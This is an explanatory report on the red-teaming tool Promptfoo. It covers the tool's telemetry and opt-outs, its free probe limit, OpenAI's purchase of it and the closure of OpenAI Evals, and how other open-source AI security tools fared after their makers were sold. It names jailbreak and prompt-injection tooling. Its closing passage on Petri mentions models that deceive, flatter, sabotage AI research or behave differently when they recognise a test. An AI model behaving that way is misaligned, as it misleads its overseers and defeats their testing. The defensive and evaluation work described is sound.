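Telemetry is usage information that a program sends to its maker. Promptfoo's *Telemetry* page states that the tool records each command, the type of each check, the types of generator and strategy used, the software version, and whether the run was part of an automated build. If the user's account details are stored on the machine, it also records their user ID, email address and login status. The tool does not record prompts, answers, test cases or keys.

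In July 2026, Promptfoo's *Frequently asked questions* said that the company collects no personally identifying information through product analytics. This seems to conflict with its telemetry, which can include an email address. A team concerned about this would be safer assuming that Promptfoo's servers receive the address.

#### What the opt-outs leave on

Three settings control most of these transfers, and each covers less than its name suggests.

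| Setting | Turns off | Leaves on |
|---|---|---|
| `PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_TELEMETRY` | Usage statistics and recordings of sessions in the web interface | Hosted inference, sharing, update checks, account and licence checks |
| `PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_REMOTE_GENERATION` | Hosted generation, where the setting supports it | Telemetry, sharing, account and licence checks, test requests from the setup forms |
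| `PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_REDTEAM_REMOTE_GENERATION` | Hosted generation for red teaming only | The same, plus hosted generation for other features, such as simulated users |

Turning telemetry off sends one last message, which records the choice and may contain the user's ID and email address. The *Security Policy* says that if a feature ignores one of these settings and sends data to a Promptfoo service, the company usually treats this as a privacy or correctness bug, not a security vulnerability.

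For offline use, Promptfoo recommends five settings and local models, but warns that the settings are not a firewall. A company that needs to be certain the tool stays offline has to block the connections itself. Promptfoo lists three addresses the tool may connect to when remote generation is on: one for generation and grading, one for telemetry, and one for recording consent to use the harmful-content generators.

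Some users already work without the hosted service. Microsoft turns off Promptfoo's remote generation by default in GenAIScript, its tool for writing scripts that call language models. This leaves fewer generators available and may make the attacks weaker. Promptfoo warns that the quality of locally generated attacks is "generally low for most models", but it gives no measurements and has a commercial interest in its hosted service.

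### The monthly limit on probes

The free edition allows 10,000 probes a month, counting each turn of a conversation as one. According to Promptfoo's *Open Source Limits*, as it stood in September 2025, the count resets on the first of the month, and users who exceed the limit can't start new red-team scans.

Suppose the shop chooses 20 generators and keeps the default of five tests each, which gives 100 adversarial inputs. It sends each input unchanged, in two simple variants such as re-encodings, and through a conversational strategy of up to ten turns.

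| Delivery | Calculation | Maximum probes |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 × 1 | 100 |
| Two single-turn variants | 100 × 2 | 200 |
| One ten-turn strategy | 100 × 10 | 1,000 |
| Total | | 1,300 |

Seven full scans use 9,100 probes, and an eighth would exceed the limit. The conversations account for more than three-quarters of those probes. Without them, a scan needs 300 probes, so the shop could run one every night of a 31-day month (9,300 probes).

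The total is higher if the single-turn variants are adaptive. If both took ten attempts per input, a scan could reach 3,100 probes, and only three scans would fit in a month. Testing the assistant as both a customer and an employee would double the number of probes.

Adaptive attacks generally stop when they succeed, so the same scan may use up the allowance faster after a team fixes its application.

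Promptfoo says the limit exists because providing inference costs it money. But its *Configuring Inference* said in January 2026 that probes also count towards it when users pay for their own model or run one locally, which costs Promptfoo little or nothing. For those users, the limit works more like a free-trial cap. The MIT licence lets users remove any usage check from their own copy of the code, but it doesn't entitle them to more hosted inference.

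### Which arrangements came before the sale

Most of these arrangements predate OpenAI's announcement on 9 March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo. The code was already under the MIT licence in September 2024, when Promptfoo (2024) added "remote strategy execution" in version 0.87.0. In 2025, Promptfoo's *GOAT Technique for Jailbreaking LLMs* described GOAT, a multi-turn strategy, as remote-only. By January 2026, several groups of generators were remote-only, including those for bias, medicine and finance.

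The limit of 10,000 probes dates from September 2025 or earlier. Agent Security Index found the same limit and licence in November 2026. OpenAI therefore bought a tool that already depended on hosted inference and restricted free use.

The history of the telemetry is less clear. The 2024 release changed the code that sends it, so Promptfoo was collecting some before the sale. In August 2025, Promptfoo's *Frequently asked questions* said that it collected no personally identifiable information and had no access to users' requests or responses. The 2026 documentation says that telemetry can include an email address and that hosted features receive prompts and answers. Hosted inference was already the default in January 2026, so the older answers about requests and responses were probably incomplete at the time. Promptfoo may have only recently begun collecting email addresses, or it may have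 collected them earlier without disclosing it.

The sale changed who may see the data. Promptfoo's *Privacy Notice* (2026), updated four days after the announcement, allows the company to disclose personal information to others in its corporate group, which now includes OpenAI. The notice covers people who use the tool for personal or household purposes, so a business would have to check its own contract.

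### What a fork would keep and lose

A *fork* is an independent project that starts from a copy of another project's code. If OpenAI closed Promptfoo or took it in a direction users disliked, anyone could fork the last MIT release. The fork would keep the test runner, the reports, the connectors to different models and 42 of the 157 generators. It would also keep 22 of the 33 strategies, including Crescendo and Tree of Attacks, but its users would have to supply the models that write attacks and grade answers.

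A fork of Promptfoo would lose the hosted generators and strategies unless the owner let it keep using the servers. Promptfoo's code has a setting that sends remote requests to a different address, so the fork could run a replacement service. But somebody would have to write the instructions for more than a hundred generators, find models that would follow them and pay for the computing. The fork would also need its own name, because the MIT licence grants no right to use the Promptfoo name.

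| | Promptfoo | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack generators a fork keeps | 42 of 157 | The published library of probes | The published datasets |
| Strategies a fork keeps | 22 of 33 | All published buffs and the methods built into probes | All published converters and attacks |
| Models for adaptive attacks | Users supply their own, without the hosted service | Run locally or supplied by the user | Supplied by the user, as now |
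| Free hosted inference | Lost | None to lose | None to lose |
| The original name | Lost | Lost | Lost |

A fork of garak or PyRIT would start with nearly everything in the original, because neither tool depends on an attack service run by its owner. Other companies already build on NVIDIA's garak. For example, *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), a tutorial published by the software company Red Hat, teaches developers to use the scanner.

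For all three tools, the people who keep adding attacks would be the hardest part to replace. Promptfoo had 23 employees when it agreed to the sale, including sales and operations staff, and volunteers maintaining a fork would struggle to match their work. Existing users would at least keep the attacks they had saved from earlier scans, including those the hosted generators produced. The shop could keep replaying its old requests for B's order after every change, but it would need another source of new ones.

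## What OpenAI has done with Promptfoo since buying it

Since buying Promptfoo in March 2026, OpenAI has kept the code public under the MIT licence and continued to support other developers' models. It has also closed its own evaluation product, recommended Promptfoo in its place, and begun offering large companies a separate managed red-teaming service. The free tool is still in development, but it is hard to tell how much of the team's new work goes into it.

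### The terms of the deal

OpenAI announced the purchase on 9 March, and Webster and D'Angelo published their own announcement the same day. Neither announcement gives a price or a valuation. Promptfoo had raised $18.4 million in July 2025, according to AppSec Santa, a directory of security software. The investment firm Insight Partners led that round, and Andreessen Horowitz took part. The amount raised gives little idea of what OpenAI paid, because it doesn't measure what the company was worth.

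The announcements don't give a closing date either. On 9 March the deal still had to meet the usual closing conditions, and the founders wrote that Promptfoo had "agreed to be acquired". The project's README file carried a notice dated 16 March that Promptfoo "has joined OpenAI", so the deal had probably closed by then.

OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that build and run AI agents. Companies would be able to use automated red teaming in Frontier to find and fix faults in an agent while developing it. Frontier would also keep records of tests and changes for companies that have to account for them. Webster and D'Angelo wrote about integrating their technology "within the model and infrastructure layers", which goes deeper than adding a scanner to a platform, but they didn't explain what this would involve.

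### The commitments and the record

The announcements and Promptfoo's project pages contain several commitments that outsiders can check, at least in part.

| Commitment | Basis | Record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same licence | README: "open source and MIT licensed" | Kept in the October release |
| Public repository | OpenAI: will continue building the open-source project | Kept, with new public code in November |
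| Many providers | Founders: support for a diverse range of models | Kept for the main rivals' models |
| Outside contributions | GitHub page: contributions remain welcome | Invitation stands, but no count of accepted changes since the sale |
| Regular releases | Implied by the founders' promise to maintain the tool | Releases continue, probably less often |
| Service to existing customers | Founders: continuity of service and support | Paid edition still available, but no independent evidence on service |

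#### Licence and repository

Neither March announcement mentions the MIT licence, so OpenAI could have moved later versions to the GPL and still kept its promise that Promptfoo would remain open source. The README has named the licence since 16 March, and Agent Security Index found it unchanged on 9 November.

The repository received new code that same day. GitHub's page for Promptfoo showed 8,187 commits (saved changes to the code) in April, and Ecosyste.ms showed 8,907 in early June. That is an increase of 720, or roughly 310 to 520 a month, depending on when in April GitHub's figure dates from. The average for the year to June was 356 a month. Unless the two services count commits differently, work on the public code did not slow down in the first few months after the sale.

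#### Releases and release notes

Promptfoo published new versions very often before the sale. These are some of the dated releases on either side of it:

| Version | Date |
|---|---|
| 0.119.12 | 24 November 2025 |
| 0.119.14 | 1 December 2025 |
| 0.120.12 | 12 January 2026 |
| *OpenAI announces the purchase* | *9 March 2026* |
| 0.121.9 | 27 April 2026 |
| 0.121.13 | 28 May 2026 |
| 0.125.1 | 25 October 2026 |

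Promptfoo published at least 12 versions in the six weeks from 1 December, or about two a week, if it skipped no version numbers. After the sale, it published about half as often, with four releases in a month. The security company Socket's page on Promptfoo listed 407 versions in the npm package registry when 0.121.9 was the latest, and Ecosyste.ms listed 411 when 0.121.13 was.

Two short periods are weak evidence of a lasting change. Commits didn't fall in the same way, so the team may be putting more changes into each release. Promptfoo had also published a release more recently than garak and PyRIT, which have not changed owners. On 9 November its latest release was 15 days old, while garak's was 24 days old and PyRIT's was more than two months old.

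The changes in each Promptfoo release have become harder to follow. Until January 2026, Promptfoo published monthly summaries that briefly explained each new feature. In April, the latest summary on the page was still January's. The gap began in February, before the sale was announced, so the sale may not be the cause.

Promptfoo still has a detailed changelog, which software compiles from the titles of code changes. The changelog is complete, but it is hard to tell from it whether this month's scan differs from last month's. It also would not normally include changes made only on Promptfoo's servers, where most of the attack generators run.

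#### Support for other companies' models

OpenAI has continued to support its competitors' models in Promptfoo. According to AppSec Santa's entry, version 0.121.6 added support for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and version 0.121.10 included improvements for Amazon's Bedrock service and Anthropic's software for building agents. Promptfoo's current list of connectors, *LLM Providers*, includes Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini models alongside OpenAI's GPT-6.

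The list also includes general connectors for any web service and for a user's own Python or JavaScript code. These protect users better than a promise does, because a team could write its own replacement in one file if OpenAI dropped a rival's connector.

There is less evidence of entirely new providers. AppSec Santa reports that version 0.121.11 added a QuiverAI provider, but the notes that Promptfoo (2026) published with version 0.120.12 in January already list it, so the later version must have extended it. The provider for Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between agents, is a better candidate. It is in the current list but in none of the monthly summaries from July 2025 to January 2026, so Promptfoo may have added it after the sale.

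A more sensitive check would measure how long Promptfoo takes to support each developer's new models. Promptfoo (2025) added Claude Opus 4.5 in version 0.119.12, and someone could compare that delay with the delay for each Claude and Gemini model released since. Nobody seems to have published that comparison. Support for a model also doesn't establish that the tool grades it fairly, which is a separate question about OpenAI's ownership.

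#### Contributions from outsiders

Anyone can still propose a change to the code, according to Promptfoo's GitHub page and contributing guide. But a company can get its own named connector only if it has the right to offer the models it serves, has an identifiable owner, shows some sign that it will last, documents how it handles data, and needs something the general connectors can't provide.

Promptfoo says it sets these conditions because its team has to maintain the code and because a named connector suggests to users that they can trust the service. The guide has no date, so OpenAI may have had nothing to do with the rules. They are reasonable, and since they are aimed mainly at anonymous resellers, they would not exclude Anthropic or Google. However, Promptfoo reserves the right to refuse a provider that meets every condition, and the people who make that decision now work for OpenAI.

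Outsiders wrote only a small part of the code even before the sale. Of the 8,907 commits that Ecosyste.ms counted, the two founders made about 62% and automated accounts about 17%. The remaining 21% came from everyone else, including Promptfoo's other employees.

No published figure separates outsiders' work before the sale from their work since. Ecosyste.ms counted 152 people and automated accounts that committed code in the year to June, but about nine months of that year came before the announcement. It has probably also missed most of the accepted *pull requests* (proposed changes), because it lists only 567 for the year against 4,267 commits, and Promptfoo combines each accepted pull request into a single commit.

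Promptfoo's release notes used to make outside contributions easier to count. In November 2025, the notes for version 0.119.5 named the author of each change, but by January the entries gave only reference numbers, so a reader has to look up each change to see who wrote it. This change also came before the sale. A reader could still count outside contributions by listing the changes accepted in the public repository since 16 March and removing those by employees and automated accounts.

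#### Service to existing customers

The commitment to existing customers is the hardest to check from outside, because their contracts and support records are private. AppSec Santa's entry, updated on 6 November, still lists a commercial edition with extra features and security certifications, which shows that the product survived. The March announcements don't specify how long OpenAI will keep Promptfoo's enterprise product separate from Frontier, which a customer would want to know before renewing.

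The same directory entry describes the future of the open-source project as unclear, eight months after the founders promised to maintain it. The entry may be out of date on this point, since it also describes OpenAI as still "acquiring" Promptfoo. Buyers who rely on directories may not have seen the later statements.

### The end of OpenAI Evals

In June 2026, OpenAI announced the end of Evals, which made Promptfoo more important to OpenAI's own customers. Evals was a hosted product for testing the quality of a model's answers, with no particular focus on attacks.

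A developer using Evals described a task, uploaded test data and chose graders. OpenAI ran the tests and displayed the results in its dashboard. In the example in OpenAI's *Working with evals*, a model sorts IT support tickets into hardware, software and other. A person labels each ticket with the right category, and the grader checks whether the model's answer matches the label exactly.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out the timetable:

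| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 3 June | OpenAI announces the end of Evals |
| 31 October | Existing tests become read-only |
| 30 November | Scheduled shutdown of the dashboard and the programming interface |

Developers had 180 days before the shutdown, but their tests became read-only after 150 days. Anyone who wanted to edit an old test while comparing it with its replacement had to do so by the end of October.

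When OpenAI announced the closure of Evals, it announced the same day that Agent Builder and its service for storing reusable prompts would shut down on the same date as Evals. It told developers to move those prompts into their own application's code. The closure of Evals therefore looks like part of a wider move away from tools that developers operate through OpenAI's dashboard. Promptfoo fits this approach because it keeps tests in a file that a team can store with its code.

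#### What moving to Promptfoo involved

In its migration guide, OpenAI (2026) describes rebuilding each test by hand:

1. Install Promptfoo and get a key for the model's provider.
2. Copy the prompts, choice of model, test cases and pass criteria into a Promptfoo configuration file.
3. Set up any tools, agents or custom connections that the test needs.
4. Run the new test and compare its prompts, criteria and answers with the original.
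5. Check that each rebuilt grader behaves as expected before relying on it.

How much work the move takes depends heavily on the type of grader. The support-ticket test should be easy to move, because an exact match gives the same result in any tool. OpenAI warns that graders that measure text similarity may produce different numbers in Promptfoo. A team that blocks a release whenever average similarity falls below 0.80 could then block a good release or let through a bad one, even though the application hasn't changed. The team would have to set a new threshold using answers it has already judged.

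Language-model judges need the most care, and OpenAI advises validating each one before using it to decide whether an application has got worse. For a team with dozens of tests that use them, validation probably takes longer than copying the configuration.

Results from earlier Evals runs don't transfer to Promptfoo either, so a team that wants a continuous record has to save them and compare them with its new results itself.

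#### A missing export button

At least one developer found that the instructions didn't match the product. In *Deprecation notice*, on OpenAI's developer forum, a user named cboisen wrote that the guide mentioned a button for exporting a test as a ready-to-run Promptfoo configuration, but that the menu it described wasn't there. The only export cboisen could find produced a JSONL file of results.

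Another participant explained that these were different kinds of export. A configuration contains the prompts, models, test cases and criteria needed to repeat a test, while the JSONL file contains only the results of a finished run. The participant added that only some types of test could be exported as a configuration, but didn't show where the export button was for those.

By December, OpenAI described only manual rebuilding in its guide and noted that this does not require an export feature. OpenAI seems to have removed the steps that cboisen tried to follow. One forum thread is not enough to tell how many people had the same trouble, but the missing export would have affected anyone who had planned to migrate automatically.

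A more serious risk is that a team doesn't notice its tests have stopped. Gonzales (2026) warned in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, a TechRepublic article published the day after the scheduled shutdown, that a release process may still approve a release when a test never ran. This can happen if the process looks only for failed answers and treats an unreachable service as having none. Teams can prevent it by requiring a minimum number of completed tests before each release. Promptfoo's sample pass-rate formula has a similar gap, so the same precaution is useful there.

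### OpenAI Red Teaming

OpenAI now directs developers to two products for red teaming. *Red teaming*, a page in its developer documentation, recommends Promptfoo as the open-source option. For enterprise customers that want a managed service, the company offers OpenAI Red Teaming, which it says can support more coordination, review and reporting than a tool running on one person's machine.

The page gives no price, list of attacks or description of the graders. It also doesn't mention Frontier or indicate whether the service runs Promptfoo's code. OpenAI Red Teaming could well be the first result of the plan announced in March, since OpenAI promised the same kind of testing and reporting for Frontier, but the documentation doesn't confirm this or show how far the promised integration with Frontier has progressed.

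The managed service has stricter terms of use than the open tool. Customers may submit only code and other assets that they own or have express authorisation to test. They also need OpenAI's written permission to use the service to analyse or report vulnerabilities in open-source or other third-party code.

The online shop could submit the assistant it wrote, but the assistant's order lookup might depend on an open-source server written by someone else. Under OpenAI's terms, the shop would need written permission before using the service to look for flaws in that server. Promptfoo's MIT licence has no such restriction, although a user still needs the right to test the target.

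### Whether the open project has gained or lost

The end of Evals gives OpenAI a practical reason to maintain Promptfoo. Developers who follow OpenAI's advice to switch now depend on the open tool for routine tests of applications built on the company's models. If the test runner broke or fell behind new models, it would hurt customers whom OpenAI had already moved off one neglected product.

The migration could also introduce more developers to red teaming. Promptfoo runs quality tests and attacks from the same installation, using the same kind of configuration file, and OpenAI's guide suggests adding red-team tests once the migrated ones work. The guide also promotes a Promptfoo add-on for Codex that can build and maintain the tests.

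It is not known whether many people have followed this path. Socket recorded 228,000 downloads of Promptfoo in one week of April, while Ecosyste.ms recorded about 416,000 in the month to early June. Either downloads fell sharply or the April week was unusual, but both figures come from before the migration could have had much effect.

OpenAI's plans can also be read less favourably, as moving the most valuable development into products it sells. The company announced in March that it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, and it now offers its managed red-teaming service only to enterprises. Unless OpenAI has added to Promptfoo's team of 23, work on a paid platform leaves the team less time for the free tool.

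The known changes to the open tool since the sale are consistent with this. The four updates that AppSec Santa lists from versions 0.121.6 to 0.121.11 all concern models and connectors, and none adds an attack. In the months before the sale, Promptfoo announced the Meta strategy in October, Hydra in November and a set of attack generators for telecommunications companies in January. But the four updates are a small selection from a long changelog and end well before October's version 0.125.1, so Promptfoo may have added attacks in versions the list leaves out.

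Promptfoo was also selling features outside the open tool long before OpenAI bought it. Most of its monthly summaries had a separate section for enterprise customers, covering features such as team permissions and audit logs. This paid development may now serve a platform belonging to one model developer, whereas before it served an independent product whose customers could use any developer's models.

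The favourable reading is stronger for ordinary evaluation than for red teaming, because OpenAI no longer has its own evaluation product to recommend. It does have a paid alternative to the open tool for red teaming, so it has less reason to add its best new attacks to the free tool. There is no direct evidence yet that it has held any back.

The next major attack strategy should indicate where Promptfoo's development is heading. The Meta and Hydra strategies already depended on Promptfoo's servers before the sale, so another hosted strategy in the free edition would continue that arrangement. A strategy that users can run entirely from the public code would suggest greater investment in the open project, while one available only through OpenAI Red Teaming or Frontier would be the first clear case of development moving away from it.

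## What happened to other tools when ownership changed

Since April 2025, larger companies have announced or completed deals to buy the owners of at least ten open-source AI security projects, including Promptfoo. Of the other nine projects, two kept receiving updates well after the sale, three stopped receiving them within five months of it, and four had already stopped before the buyer announced the deal. Only one of the nine, CyberArk's FuzzyAI, is a red-teaming tool. The others are filters, scanners and a collection of exploits, so they are an imperfect guide to Promptfoo's future.

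### Five possible outcomes

An open-source tool can meet any of five outcomes after a sale:

- *Maintained on the same terms*: the new owner keeps updating the public code under the same licence and adds no new conditions for using it.
- *Absorbed into a product*: the owner moves the tool's functions into something it sells.
- *Renamed*: the tool continues under another name, usually the buyer's.
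- *Relicensed*: later versions come out under different legal terms.
- *Abandoned*: the owner stops changing the code, or archives the repository, which makes it read-only.

These can overlap. A company can rename a tool and build it into a product while still updating the public code.

Owners rarely announce that they have stopped work on a tool, so outsiders usually have to infer it from the date of the last change. Six months without a change is a reasonable cut-off, though a small, finished tool can go longer and still be useful.

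### The record since 2025

| Project | Type | Buyer and date | Latest known activity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Red-teaming tool | OpenAI, announced 9 Mar 2026 | Code changed 9 Nov 2026 | Maintained on the same terms |
| FuzzyAI | Red-teaming tool | Palo Alto Networks, closed 11 Feb 2026 | Code changed 6 Feb 2026 | Probably abandoned |
| LLM Guard | Filter | Palo Alto Networks, closed 22 Jul 2025 | Updated 15 Dec 2025, archived 9 Jul 2026 | Abandoned |
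| Rebuff | Filter | Same deal | Code changed 7 Aug 2024, archived 16 May 2025 | Abandoned before the deal |
| ModelScan | Scanner for model files | Same deal | Updated 18 Feb 2026 | Maintained on the same terms, at least until then |
| NB Defense | Scanner for data-science notebooks | Same deal | Updated 6 Feb 2025 | Probably abandoned before the deal |
| Vulnhuntr | Code scanner | Same deal | Updated 6 Feb 2025 | Probably abandoned before the deal |
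| AI Exploits | Collection of exploits | Same deal | Updated 23 Oct 2024 | Probably abandoned before the deal |
| mcp-scan | Scanner for agents' tools | Snyk, June 2025 | Code changed 26 Aug 2026 | Renamed, with new conditions |
| Agentic Radar | Scanner for agent workflows | Zscaler, announced 3 Nov 2025 | Code changed 27 Nov 2025 | Probably abandoned |

None of these buyers is known to have changed a project's licence, so anyone checking only the licence files would have missed every important change in the table.

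#### Protect AI's projects

Six of the ten projects belonged to Protect AI, a Seattle company that sold security products for machine learning. Palo Alto Networks announced on 28 April 2025 that it would buy the company. GeekWire put the price at about $500 million, according to Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Protect AI, aims to secure AI ecosystems* (2025). The deal closed on 22 July (Palo Alto Networks, 2025).

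Protect AI had stopped updating much of its free software before Palo Alto Networks acquired the company. In March 2026, Protect AI's GitHub page showed no updates to NB Defense or Vulnhuntr since February 2025, and none to AI Exploits since October 2024. Palo Alto Networks could have revived these projects but apparently didn't.

Protect AI probably dropped Rebuff, which screened prompts for injection attempts, in favor of LLM Guard, a broader filter it acquired later. It had acquired Rebuff, an existing open-source project, in July 2023 and continued developing it, according to Dark Reading's *Protect AI Releases 3 AI/ML Security Tools as Open Source*. Rebuff's last release came out in January 2024, and on January 31 Protect AI (2024) announced that it had bought Laiyer AI, the maker of LLM Guard.

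Cankurt writes in *Rebuff*, an entry in the AppSec Santa directory, that Protect AI then moved its work on prompt injection to LLM Guard. Rebuff's code last changed in August 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms. Protect AI archived the repository 18 days after Palo Alto Networks announced that it was buying the company. The coming sale may have prompted the archiving, but by then the code had not changed for nine months.

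A company that owns two overlapping tools has an obvious reason to drop one. OpenAI kept the tool it had bought and closed its own, Evals.

LLM Guard is the clearest example of a tool declining after a sale. According to Cankurt's *LLM Guard*, it offers 15 kinds of check on prompts and 20 on a model's replies. Its last release came out in May 2025, after the Palo Alto deal was announced but before it closed, though the repository received an update that December. *LLM Guard Is Archived* (Ben, 2026) dates the archiving to 9 July 2026, just under a year after the sale closed.

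Ben writes for Grepture, which sells a competing product that the article recommends as a replacement. But Cankurt also reports that the repository is archived and that Protect AI no longer maintains the code or the models that come with it.

If the online shop had used LLM Guard to screen delivery notes for planted instructions, the filter would still run, but it would look for the kinds of attack its makers knew about in 2025. Nobody at Protect AI would fix a newly discovered flaw in it. The shop might not notice, because LLM Guard still installs normally and looks popular. Its GitHub stars rose from about 2,700 in March 2026 to 3,200 in October, with no new release in that time.

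In October 2025, Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced version 2.0 of Prisma AIRS, its paid AI security platform, as an upgrade that "completes the native integration" of Protect AI. It includes Protect AI's commercial red-teaming product, Recon. It isn't clear whether the platform also uses code from LLM Guard, Protect AI's free filter.

ModelScan, which looks for malicious code hidden in model files, did better. TrustThink's *ModelScan* (2026) lists a version released on 10 September 2025, seven weeks after the sale closed, and Protect AI's GitHub page shows an update in February 2026. According to Cankurt's *Protect AI Guardian*, Protect AI built its paid scanner, Guardian, on ModelScan, so the new owner has a practical reason to maintain it.

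That reason is not a guarantee, however. Protect AI had also planned a commercial version of LLM Guard, and the free version was still archived.

#### A volunteer fork of LLM Guard

Someone has since forked LLM Guard. The fork's PyPI page, *LLM Guard Rails*, describes it as actively maintained and lists fixes for several bugs and for two security problems in LLM Guard's dependencies, support for newer Python versions, and one new scanner. The code is in an individual's GitHub account, and the page names no company behind it.

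Keeping a filter's code running is easier than retraining the models that recognise prompt injection, which takes fresh examples of attacks and computing time. The listed improvements don't include this retraining. Ben advises against a private fork unless a company must control its own source code and has staff to maintain it.

#### mcp-scan becomes Snyk Agent Scan

Snyk, which sells tools for finding security flaws in code, bought the Swiss start-up Invariant Labs in June 2025. Invariant's best-known free tool, mcp-scan, checks MCP servers for problems such as instructions hidden in tool descriptions. It is now called Snyk Agent Scan. Homebrew's *snyk-agent-scan* page lists the old name and an Apache 2.0 licence.

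The sale doesn't seem to have slowed the work. Ecosyste.ms counted 595 commits by late August 2026. The project averaged about 37 commits a month in its first four and a half months (169 in total), a period mostly before the sale, and about 36 a month in the year since (426 in total). Version 0.6.0 came out in August 2026, and the tool now also scans agent *skills*, which are packages of instructions that give an agent new abilities.

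The conditions of use are stricter than the licence suggests. According to Snyk's project page in May 2026, users need a Snyk account and an access token to run a scan. The tool sends skills, tool names and tool descriptions to Snyk for analysis. Snyk treats large-scale scanning through the standard service as abuse and may block the account. Snyk doesn't accept outside code contributions, but people can report bugs and suggest features.

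GearScope's *Snyk Agent Scan* (2026) tested the tool in May without a token. The tool could find agents on the machine and list their components, but the reviewer could not run its vulnerability scan.

At the shop, an engineer who scanned the order-lookup server would send Snyk the descriptions of the server's functions. The scan would also start the server, because Agent Scan has to run a local server to read its descriptions. Snyk recommends running untrusted servers in a sandbox.

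Some of Agent Scan's dependence on a hosted service predates Snyk, since the original mcp-scan already sent tool descriptions to Invariant Labs for checking. A fork of Agent Scan would need to replace Snyk's service, just as a fork of Promptfoo would need to replace the hosted attack generators.

#### Agentic Radar and FuzzyAI

Agentic Radar scans the workflows of AI agents for security problems. Its maker, SPLX, mainly sold a commercial red-teaming platform with more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Zscaler, a network security company, announced on 3 November 2025 that it was buying SPLX. In October 2026, beam's tracking page *Is splx-ai/agentic-radar still actively maintained?* (2026) still listed 27 November 2025 as the date of the last change to Agentic Radar.

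SPLX had begun moving Agentic Radar into its paid product before Zscaler bought the company. In spring 2025, SPLX, then called SplxAI, said the tool would be available in its commercial platform within 30 days. Although the timing suggests the sale was the cause, Zscaler may have finished a move that was already under way.

FuzzyAI, which searches for jailbreaks automatically, is the closest comparison with Promptfoo. CyberArk released it as open source in December 2024 and said the tool had jailbroken every major model tested (CyberArk, 2024). Palo Alto Networks bought CyberArk for its main business, which was controlling who can log in to what, and presented the purchase as a way to make identity security a core part of its own business (Palo Alto Networks, 2026).

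The sale closed on 11 February 2026, five days after the last change to FuzzyAI's code. When Agent Security Index checked on 9 November, the project had been inactive for nine months.

Palo Alto Networks already owned a commercial red-teaming product, Recon, so it had little use for a second tool from a research team. This may be why FuzzyAI ended up like Rebuff. Promptfoo is in a stronger position because OpenAI bought the company for its testing technology and has directed customers to the open-source tool.

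#### Deals with no open tool to follow

Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, but Robust Intelligence mainly sold a closed platform, so there is no comparable public tool to track. Its researchers had helped develop Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a method that garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo now include. A published method can outlast its inventors' company because other people can reimplement it.

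Anaconda, which distributes Python software, announced its purchase of Enkrypt AI on 4 August 2026. Enkrypt AI is the only one of the six commercial platforms listed in Agent Security Index that publishes its prices. In November it still had a free plan, with paid plans at $149 and $1,499 a month.

CrowdStrike agreed in early November 2026 to buy Dreadnode, maker of the red-teaming agent mentioned earlier. Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that put the price at $95 million. CrowdStrike expects to complete the deal in the quarter ending in January 2027 and to offer the product through Falcon, its security platform.

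It is too early to say how the acquisition will affect Dreadnode, but its recent growth provides a baseline. In May 2026, its researchers described more than 45 attacks and 450 ways of transforming a prompt. By November, Agent Security Index listed more than 70 attacks and 600 transformations. If that growth stops after the deal closes, the change will be easy to see.

### Tools that slowed down without a sale

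Open-source projects often stall even when their owner doesn't change. promptmap, a prompt-injection scanner by the developer Utku Sen, had gone 11 months without an update when Agent Security Index checked, longer than FuzzyAI. AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich, had gone five months. Researchers often move on after publishing a benchmark, and individual maintainers can run out of time.

DeepTeam shows that a free tool can also lose ground without a change of owner, when its developers favor a product that earns money. It had gone almost a year without a release, and its developers also sell a platform, Confident AI. *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026*, by the company's co-founder, Ip, ranks that platform first and lists DeepTeam as an alternative that lacks a user interface.

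Two of the ten open-source tools in Agent Security Index's comparison have changed hands. Promptfoo is active, but FuzzyAI had gone more than six months without a change. Of the eight tools that weren't sold, only promptmap had gone that long. Two sold tools are too few to show whether a sale makes inactivity more likely, because a single small correction to FuzzyAI in the summer would have left neither of them inactive.

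Comparing each project with its own past is more informative. Work on Agent Scan continued at the same pace after the sale, and Promptfoo's public code showed no slowdown in its first few months under OpenAI. LLM Guard, however, went from regular maintenance to none. Rebuff and Protect AI's three other idle projects had declined before their ownership changed.

Timing can still mislead in the buyer's favour, because founders who are negotiating a sale may neglect a free tool for months before the deal is announced. An outsider would then date the decline to before the sale. The four idle projects at Protect AI stopped about three to nine months before the announcement, so neglect during negotiations could explain NB Defense and Vulnhuntr, though it is less likely to explain Rebuff.

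### Other kinds of owner

garak and PyRIT belong to large companies that developed them further instead of buying a finished business. Both are in good health. garak's code had changed three days before the November count and PyRIT's on the day itself. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Microsoft and other model developers use PyRIT extensively to test their models, which gives Microsoft a reason to keep it working whether or not anyone pays for it.

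PyRIT is also part of Microsoft's commercial Foundry platform, which shows that a paid version and a healthy public one can coexist, at least when the owner's engineers depend on the public one. But users have no more formal control over PyRIT or garak than over Promptfoo.

Inspect is publicly funded through the UK AI Security Institute, which needs a framework for its own evaluations and has no competing product to sell. The institute's priorities can change with the government's. In February 2025, ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and put more emphasis on security. Development of Inspect continued, and it is now among the most frequently updated tools of its kind.

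Petri has moved to an independent body. Anthropic released it in October 2025 as a set of tests for tendencies such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. An auditor model simulates situations and talks to the model under test, and another model scores the transcripts. Petri tests the behaviour of models more than the security of applications, but it uses the same basic loop as a red-teaming tool.

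Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said it did this to keep Petri independent of any AI developer, so that people across the industry would trust its results.

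Petri 3.0, a substantial new version, coincided with the handover. It separates the auditor from the model under test so that users can change either one. An add-on called Dish runs tests with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software, because a model that recognises an artificial test may behave differently. Petri 3.0 also works with Bloom, another Anthropic tool, which examines one chosen behaviour in more depth.

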